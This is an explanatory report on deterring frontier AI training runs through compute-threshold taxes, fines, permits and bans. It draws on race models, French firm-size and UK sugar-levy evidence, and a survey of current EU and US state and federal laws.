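# Taxes, penalties, clawbacks and caps on frontier AI training compute

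## What is a training compute threshold, and why aim a deterrent at it?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computing work above which a rule applies to the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train a model by running many calculations over a large body of data, and models trained with more calculations have generally been more capable. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law. Developers who cross them take on duties such as reporting and risk assessment, and can be fined for neglecting those duties. The laws do not charge developers for the size of the training run itself.

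Governments could go further and make very large runs expensive or illegal, through taxes, tradable permits, bans, the withdrawal of subsidies or stricter liability. Most of these deterrents exist only as proposals. The economic argument for them starts from externalities, which are costs that an activity, such as running a smoky factory, imposes on people who have no say in it and get no compensation. A developer that trains a very powerful model collects the revenue, while strangers bear most of the damage if somebody uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer therefore has reason to train bigger models, and to train them sooner, than it would if it also had to pay for the damage. Benefits can spill over to other people too, and governments would have to subtract these benefits from the harm to set a deterrent at the right strength.

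### Counting the operations in a training run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Totals run to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the second being a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For language models a standard approximation gives the total from two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

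Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to correct the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

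6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, lists the same figure because it also worked from parameter count and dataset size. Many developers publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from what it knows about the chips and the length of the run, or from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

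After the main training run, called pre-training, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Sources disagree on whether a threshold should count this later compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the fine-tuning they knew of usually took about 1% as much compute. A recital to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic data. The case for excluding post-training has weakened since 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its pre-training progress, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from it that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

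Training compute figures usually exclude experiments. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute for a model's final training run. It put OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 spending went to experiments, so a charge on final runs alone would miss most of that year's spending.

### Computing stock

The word "compute" also refers to hardware. *Computing stock* means the chips and data centres that a developer owns or controls, as distinct from training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute spent on a task to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, computing stock is roughly the car's engine. Engineers rate chips in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second,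 and Heim and Koessler calculate that it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

A developer's stock of chips limits which training runs it can do and how fast. Sixteen of Nvidia's newer H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that the largest site then operating could complete those runs within a month. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

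Developers use far more hardware than one site holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Both companies rent most of this hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a tax on ownership would fall first on those providers. A rule can set its threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run or by the capacity of the hardware. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, had one reporting threshold for training runs and another for computing clusters.

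### An example run, and the largest runs known

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times larger, would cost about $500 million.

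MIRI's figure is round, but a separate estimate is close to it. Epoch AI calculated that Grok 4, the model Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of H100 time. At rental prices of roughly $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million for a run about the same size as the example. Epoch AI warns that its inputs rest on vague public statements by xAI. At Heim and Koessler's older rate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the example run would cost $350 million, though they called their assumed rental price optimistic. None of these sums includes salaries or experiments. They will also become outdated, since the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, according to a figure Heim and Koessler cite.

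Half a billion dollars is a much larger sum for a start-up than for a leading developer. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a training run like Grok 4's, at the same efficiency, the run would have taken about six days. In practice, OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers, and its chips are spread across many locations.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the record should have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Somebody may have done a run that large in private. There appear to be no well-founded published estimates for individual flagship models of 2026, because developers treat the numbers as trade secrets.

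The closest thing to a disclosure is a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (IT之家). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training. Another user replied that if this is true only of "most" models, Anthropic's biggest ones could still have used more. If McCandlish is right, the example run is several times larger than much of what the leading companies now train, and a deterrent that starts just below that size would miss many of the models that worry regulators.

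### Why regulators aim at compute

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and needed up to dozens of megawatts of power. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Satellite images can show a building like that, but not what the chips inside are doing. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

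Compute can also be withheld, because a chip can only do one customer's work at a time and its owner can disconnect a user. An algorithm can't be withheld once a paper describing it is public, since anyone can copy it for free. Withholding chips from a whole country is harder. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total.

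The third reason is that officials can count compute. Chips come in units with published specifications, and a developer can estimate the FLOP in a run before starting it. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

Finally, few companies make the hardware. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips that year, but design has since become less of a bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's in-house TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Ownership remains concentrated, with five cloud companies holding around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63%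 in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should act at the training stage because rules on how people use the finished model would be harder to enforce. A copy of a trained model runs on comparatively little hardware, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states that steal one will ignore the rules. Training is the last stage at which the activity is still large and concentrated in a few hands.

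### A first filter for risk

Even if compute is easy to govern, a deterrent aimed at it only makes sense if compute tracks danger. Heim and Koessler connect the two in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its rate of error on the task it trains on, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to criminals and more people come to depend on it. Each step holds only loosely, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

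Training compute is an imperfect measure of how capable or dangerous a model is. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A small specialised model, such as one that works on biological sequences, could be dangerous with a fraction of the compute. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

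Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models that deserve closer scrutiny and spares other developers the paperwork. The selected models are then tested, and further rules apply to any that pass a *capability threshold*, such as being able to automate AI research or to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the requirement it triggers should be.

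That principle is awkward for deterrents, because a large tax or a ban would rest on the crude measure alone. Catching a harmless model by mistake does little damage if the developer only has to notify a regulator, but a great deal if it faces a $500 million tax bill or a ban. MIRI accepts that capability would be the better target and that FLOP track it only roughly, but argues that nobody can test a model before it exists, and that testing the finished model is too late if it turns out to be uncontrollable. Which side is right depends largely on how bad the worst case is. Somebody who fears that one training run could be catastrophic has good reason to accept a crude measure that works in advance. For harms that society can repair afterwards, such as ordinary fraud, Heim and Koessler's two-step procedure is less wasteful.

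### Duties, charges and prohibitions

A threshold can be used in three ways. The first is to trigger duties, as in current law, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The example run would use fifty times the EU threshold and five times the state threshold, and its developer could lawfully proceed by meeting the duties.

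A threshold can also mark the point where a charge begins. If a government taxed compute above 10^26 FLOP at, say, $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the example run would owe $400 million on the 4 × 10^26 FLOP above the threshold. The run would still be legal, and a developer that expected to earn enough from the model would pay the tax and go ahead.

A threshold can also ban training runs above a certain size. MIRI's draft agreement prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the example run, and developers cannot pay for an exemption. The draft also sets a lower threshold that triggers duties. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, obtain approval in advance and submit to monitoring.

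The main instruments that a government could attach to a threshold are these:

- Fines make a developer pay for crossing a line unlawfully, or for neglecting the duties that come with crossing it.
- A compute tax puts a price on operations performed or on computing stock.
- Tradable permits cap the total compute in use and let developers buy and sell shares of it.
- A prohibition makes training above the line illegal, whatever the developer is willing to pay.
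- Subsidy conditions deny public money to developers who cross the line, and a clawback obliges them to repay what they have already received.
- Liability rules, compulsory insurance and deposits make a developer answer financially for the harm its model may cause.

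## How large must a penalty be to keep a developer below the line?

A developer deciding whether to train above a threshold weighs what it would gain by crossing against what crossing would cost. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment*, published in 1968. In its simplest form, a penalty deters when

chance of detection × penalty > private gain from crossing.

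"Detection" here means that the regulator notices the training run, proves who did it and collects the penalty. The developer escapes if any of these steps fails. The private gain is the extra profit over what the developer would earn from the best model it could lawfully train, so it is usually smaller than the new model's total revenue.

Suppose that the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would add $500 million to its developer's costs and $3.5 billion (an invented figure) to its revenue. The private gain is then $3 billion, and if the developer is sure to be caught, any penalty above that sum deters it. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $6 billion, and at 10% it has to exceed $30 billion. In theory, a government could save money on inspectors by setting larger fines, but only up to the value of the company, because it can't collect more than the company owns.

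The formula also assumes that developers care only about the average result. Becker reasoned that offenders who respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally harsher punishment must enjoy risk. Better detection would deter a company run by such people more than a proportionally larger fine would.

A regulator can deter violations with a smaller fine if it also takes away the model. Suppose it catches half of all violators and makes them delete the model before it earns anything. The developer in the example would then spend $500 million for a 50% chance of earning $3.5 billion, an average gain of $1.25 billion before any fine. A fine above $2.5 billion would be enough to deter it, compared with $6 billion if it kept the model.

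In practice the regulator does not know the private gain from crossing the line, because it is a forecast made inside the company. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a corrective tax misses its target when developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. Fines have a similar problem, since one developer may expect to earn ten times as much from crossing the line as another. The paper instead proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. This procedure applies to finished systems, so it comes too late to address risks from the training itself.

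### When a rival can cross too

The gain from crossing also depends on what competitors do. In this example, two developers each choose whether to stay below the line or cross it. The table shows one developer's payoffs in billions of dollars, using invented numbers. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival stays below | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays below | 10 | 4 |
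| Developer crosses | 14 | 6 |

If the rival stays below, crossing raises the developer's payoff from 10 to 14, a gain of 4. If the rival crosses, crossing raises it from 4 to 6, a gain of 2. Crossing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more whatever the rival does. Both developers cross and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed below. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs do not include the harm to everyone else.

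Now let a government charge developers for crossing. The result depends on where the charge falls relative to the two gains:

| Certain charge ($ billion) | Fine with the same effect at 50% detection ($ billion) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 4 | Both cross and pay |
| Between 2 and 4 | Between 4 and 8 | One crosses, the other stays below |
| Above 4 | Above 8 | Neither crosses |

At a charge of 3, a developer gains 1 by crossing the line if its rival stays below, but loses 1 by crossing if its rival already has. One developer therefore crosses and keeps 11 after paying the charge, while the other stays below and is left with 4. If they decide at the same time, each may cross with a probability of one half, in which case both cross a quarter of the time. With ordinary pollution, stopping one of two factories is half a success, but stopping one of two developers may achieve very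 little if a single very large model could cause the damage by itself.

A charge based on the cost of training could also be too small to deter either developer. With these numbers, both would cross the line and pay the $0.4 billion tax worked out earlier for the example run. The charge has to depend on how much a developer could gain by crossing. If a developer that crossed alone could earn 40 instead of 14, the charge would have to exceed 30, even though the training run cost no more.

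### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the more detailed versions of this game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

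*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In this newer model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

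The two results differ largely because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and react, whereas the teams in the 2013 model commit to a level of safety once. The safest reading is that a regulator that has to detect training runs needs the information, but should think carefully before sharing it with competing developers.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when the shared risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern neither firm would want to depart from. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back without any government making them. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible. Faster safety research and greater patience about future profits also favour restraint.

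The two-developer game works similarly if each crossing carries a chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies. With the payoffs in the table, crossing remains dominant if that chance is below about 29%, and staying below the line becomes dominant if it is above about 33%. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other. At 30%, a developer whose rival has crossed gains only $0.14 billion by crossing too, so the $0.4 billion tax, which was far too small before, would keep both below the line.

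To be in that position, a developer would have to believe that the risk was enormous and that the disaster would hit its own business. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they would not be restrained by the kind of harm for which penalties are most needed, such as a disaster that killed strangers but left the companies solvent.

Racing can also lead developers to cross the line even when a fine makes the training run unprofitable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. If every payoff in the table were 7 lower, two developers that both crossed would lose 1 each, but one that stayed behind while its rival crossed would lose 3, so both would still cross. To deter them, the penalty has to make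 crossing worse than being left behind.

Falling behind seems to affect people's choices as well as the results of mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Playing this game is very different from making decisions on a company's board, but if boards behave similarly, a uniform fine that deters the leader could fail to deter the company in second place.

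The most detailed numbers come from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

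Racing labs in this model spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that half to 0.06%, lengthen the time to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. The results are therefore illustrative, as Gan acknowledges.

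His comparison of motives is more useful for sizing a penalty. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning the prize, but only 0.25% by bringing the money sooner. If a lab's expected payoff were $400 billion (an invented figure), each month gained would be worth about $10 billion in better odds. A charge would have to take away roughly that much per month to cancel the incentive to race for the prize.

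Partial deterrence works better in Gan's model than in the two-developer game, because Gan's labs can slow down gradually, while the developers in the table can only cross the line or stay below it. Halving how strongly the contest rewards a head start cuts research from 50% of compute to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A real threshold has some of both features, because a developer chooses whether to cross it and then how far to go.

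Firms can also move too fast without a race. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while it is still learning about the risks. They found that adoption should be gradual, and that if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. They also found that firms that do not bear all the damage adopt at an inefficient pace, and that regulating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. A compute threshold has this limitation because it treats a drug research model the same as a general chatbot of the same size.

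### The 2026 calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

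In the two-developer game, companies have a reason to ask for limits on themselves. A charge above $4 billion that binds both developers keeps both below the line, so neither pays it, and each developer's payoff rises from 6 to 10. If only one developer holds back, its payoff falls from 6 to 4 while its rival's rises to 14. The executives may also simply be worried about the danger, and the two motives can't be told apart from the game alone.

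Gan similarly finds that when one of his three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the other two slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

The main agreement so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab has as much to gain from racing as before. More safety work could still help. In his model, raising the share of compute that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs race faster in response and offset part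 of the benefit.

Some critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. A line that newcomers may not cross could preserve the profits of companies that crossed it before the rule began. A government could partly answer this objection by also charging developers that already have models above the line. Other critics argue that foreign or less careful rivals will press ahead whatever American firms agree. This objection is about how many competitors the penalty reaches. In the game, charging only one developer leaves that developer with 4 and does not stop the other.

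### Notches and kinks

Besides deciding whether to cross the line, developers choose how large to make a training run, and the shape of the charge affects that choice. Economists distinguish between notches and kinks. A fixed fine of $2 billion for any run above 10^26 FLOP creates a notch, where the total cost jumps as soon as a developer crosses the line. A tax of $1 million on each 10^24 FLOP above the line creates a kink, where every further unit costs more but the total does not jump.

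A notch most strongly deters developers that want to go slightly over the line. Nobody would pay $2 billion to train a model 5% larger than the largest they could train without a fine, so these developers cut their runs to just under the line. A developer that wants to go far over the line may find the $2 billion worth paying. Once it decides to pay, the fine gives it no reason to stop at 5 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^27.

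In an invented example, computing costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, as before. Each doubling of compute above 10^26 FLOP is worth $1 billion to a large developer with many customers and $0.3 billion to a smaller one. Each developer picks the amount of compute that leaves it the most money.

| | No rule | Fixed fine of $2 billion | Tax of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
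| Large developer's run (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^26 |
| Smaller developer's run (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The fixed fine brings the smaller developer down to the line but leaves the large developer's run unchanged, while the tax halves both runs. The large developer pays $2 billion under the fine and only about $0.6 billion under the tax, so the tax restrains it more while costing it less. A fine of $2.6 billion would keep the large developer below the line too, because crossing is worth about $2.5 billion to it. A regulator that wants to use a notch therefore needs to know the most that any developer in the market would gain by crossing, and it gets little from a fine just below that amount.

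### French firms at the 50-employee line

Governments have long set size thresholds for companies, and economists have measured how companies respond. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also share profits, report every employment contract to the authorities each month and follow costlier procedures for collective dismissals.

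Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates are for about 200,000 manufacturing firms in 2000. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a smooth curve called a power law. They looked for departures from that curve and estimated what cost would produce them.

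The French firm-size curve breaks at 50 employees, with more firms than expected just under 50, fewer than expected between 50 and about 58, and a lower curve than expected beyond that. Firms also tended to stay just below the line. 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that a firm's total costs jump by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage when it hires its 50th employee. After that, each additional worker costs 2.3% more than without the rule. The small fixed cost alone could produce the pile-up below 50 and the gap above it, but it would not shrink firms far above the line. The lower curve among large firms is therefore the evidence for the added cost per worker. In the researchers' main scenario, large firms were about 5% smaller than they would have been without the rule.

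Some of the missing growth may have happened but gone unreported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a significant share of companies deliberately under-report their staff. In its summary of the research, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, IPP advises caution with studies that estimate the cost of the duties by assuming that firms obey them.

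Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating could explain much, because workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also found that investment per worker and working hours rose near the line, which a firm has no obvious reason to fake. Firms probably both underreported their workers and limited their hiring. A regulator who counted the models reported at just under 10^26 FLOP would likewise not know how many developers had really held back.

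### Soft drinks below the sugar limit

The UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy comes closer to a charge on a product's design. Since April 2018, manufacturers and importers have paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 24 pence on drinks with more. They pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams. The rate is flat within each band, so the levy has two notches. A company saves 18 pence a litre by reducing a drink from 5.1 grams to 4.9, but nothing by reducing one from 14 grams to 10.

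In *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) analysed 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. The share of eligible drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell from 51.7% to 15.4%, which was 33.8 percentage points lower than if the trend from before the announcement had continued. Exempt fruit juices and milk drinks, used as a check, showed little sign of a similar change.

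After the levy began, the researchers saw a peak in drinks with between 4.5 and 5.0 grams of sugar, just under the limit. Much of the response came before the levy took effect. The government had announced it in March 2016, two years ahead, and 50 days before it began, the share of drinks above the limit was already 19.5 percentage points below trend. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a later study of one large supermarket, found that the share of drinks below 5 grams continued to rise gradually until March 2020.

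Scarborough and colleagues counted products, not sales. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* tracked purchases by about 22,000 households. A year after the levy began, they bought 85.8% less of the drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar than the earlier trend implied, but only 37.8% less of those with 8 grams or more. A notch should produce this larger fall just above the line. But drinks can also move from the top band into the middle one, and customers changed their habits, so the figures don't isolate the notch's effect.

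### From many firms to a few rich ones

The bunching below the line should carry over to AI. If a large fixed cost begins at 10^26 FLOP, regulators should expect training runs of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The French evidence also suggests that a cost that rises with size, unlike a fixed cost, restrains firms far above the line. Other parts of the comparison are weaker.

The levy was small, adding about 6 pence to the cost of a 330 ml can in the middle band, and manufacturers could avoid it by changing a recipe. A leading AI developer may have no equally good way to make up for a smaller training run, and it can afford a large penalty. A $400 million charge would have been less than 5% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2025. The same charge could ruin a start-up, so a fixed penalty may deter start-ups, which worry regulators least, without deterring the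 leading developers.

A French firm that stays at 49 employees loses little if a competitor grows to 60, but an AI developer that stays below a compute threshold may lose its leading position to a rival. That risk also adds to the private gain from crossing, so a larger penalty is needed to offset that gain.

The number of firms also affects what counts as success. Averages over 200,000 companies or thousands of drinks are informative because one exception hardly changes the total. With three or four developers at the frontier, the outcome depends on a few decisions, and statistics from France cannot predict what one board will do. A charge that persuades most developers to stay below the line is useful if the damage adds up gradually, but if one crossing could be catastrophic, a charge that some developer might be willing to pay is a poor safeguard, and a limit on the quantity of compute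 looks more attractive.

The effect on competition may differ too. In France, small firms gained because they escaped the duties and paid lower wages once larger firms' demand for workers fell. An AI threshold would spare small developers as long as they stayed small, but it would charge any that tried to catch up. Whether it protected the leaders would depend on how the law treated models they had already trained.

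Advance notice could also backfire, because a developer with two years' notice could train the largest model it can afford before the charge begins and sell access to it for years afterwards. British drinks manufacturers, by contrast, used their two years to take sugar out, and nothing they produced before the levy began in April 2018 gave them a lasting advantage.

Finally, developers would have more reason to cross the line each year, whereas a soft drink maker needs no more sugar this year than last. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer content with 10^26 FLOP this year will want 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. The pressure may build more slowly now that the largest known run has fallen behind that trend. Even so, a fixed charge that deters a developer from going just above the line today could become a fee it is willing to pay, unless the charge rises with the size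 of the run or the value of being first.

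## What does crossing a threshold cost a developer under today's laws?

Crossing a compute threshold carries no fine under today's laws, but neglecting the duties that come with it does. A company that trained the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, published the required documents and reported its accidents would owe no fine.

A developer that cares only about money will choose the cheaper of two courses, so

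cost of crossing = the smaller of (cost of meeting the duties) and (chance of detection × fine for ignoring them).

If the fine is too small, some developers will ignore the duties and risk being fined. They will comply if the fine is large enough, but once every developer complies, raising it further adds nothing to the cost of a large training run. So these laws can raise the cost of crossing a threshold by at most the cost of compliance.

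### The thresholds in law and in draft

The table lists the main laws and bills as they stood in December 2026. Penalties are maximums unless the table says otherwise.

| Law or bill | Line (FLOP) | What crossing triggers | Penalty for neglecting the duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
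| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
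| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, reports, audits | $1 million per violation | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
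| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Duties in three tiers, set by revenue and spending | $1 million per violation per day | In the House; under revision |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol before training, shutdown capability, audits | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 10^26 | Participation in a federal testing programme | At least $1 million a day | Proposed September 2025; not enacted |

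Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order contained no fine, but anyone who wilfully breaks the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

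The EU has the lowest threshold and the largest fine. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings its provider under the rules on systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer could train above the threshold and largely avoid them by not selling there.

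California's SB 53 places light duties on every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

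New York and Illinois largely copied this design. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's yearly audit as the main addition, with no equivalent in the other two states. Developers in Illinois have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury, according to a guide to the law by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois penalties mirror New York's. New York's legislature first passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

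### The federal bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and, according to Mondaq, overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* put the penalty at $1 million per violation.

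The two representatives introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, or has started to. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the previous three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department.
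- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

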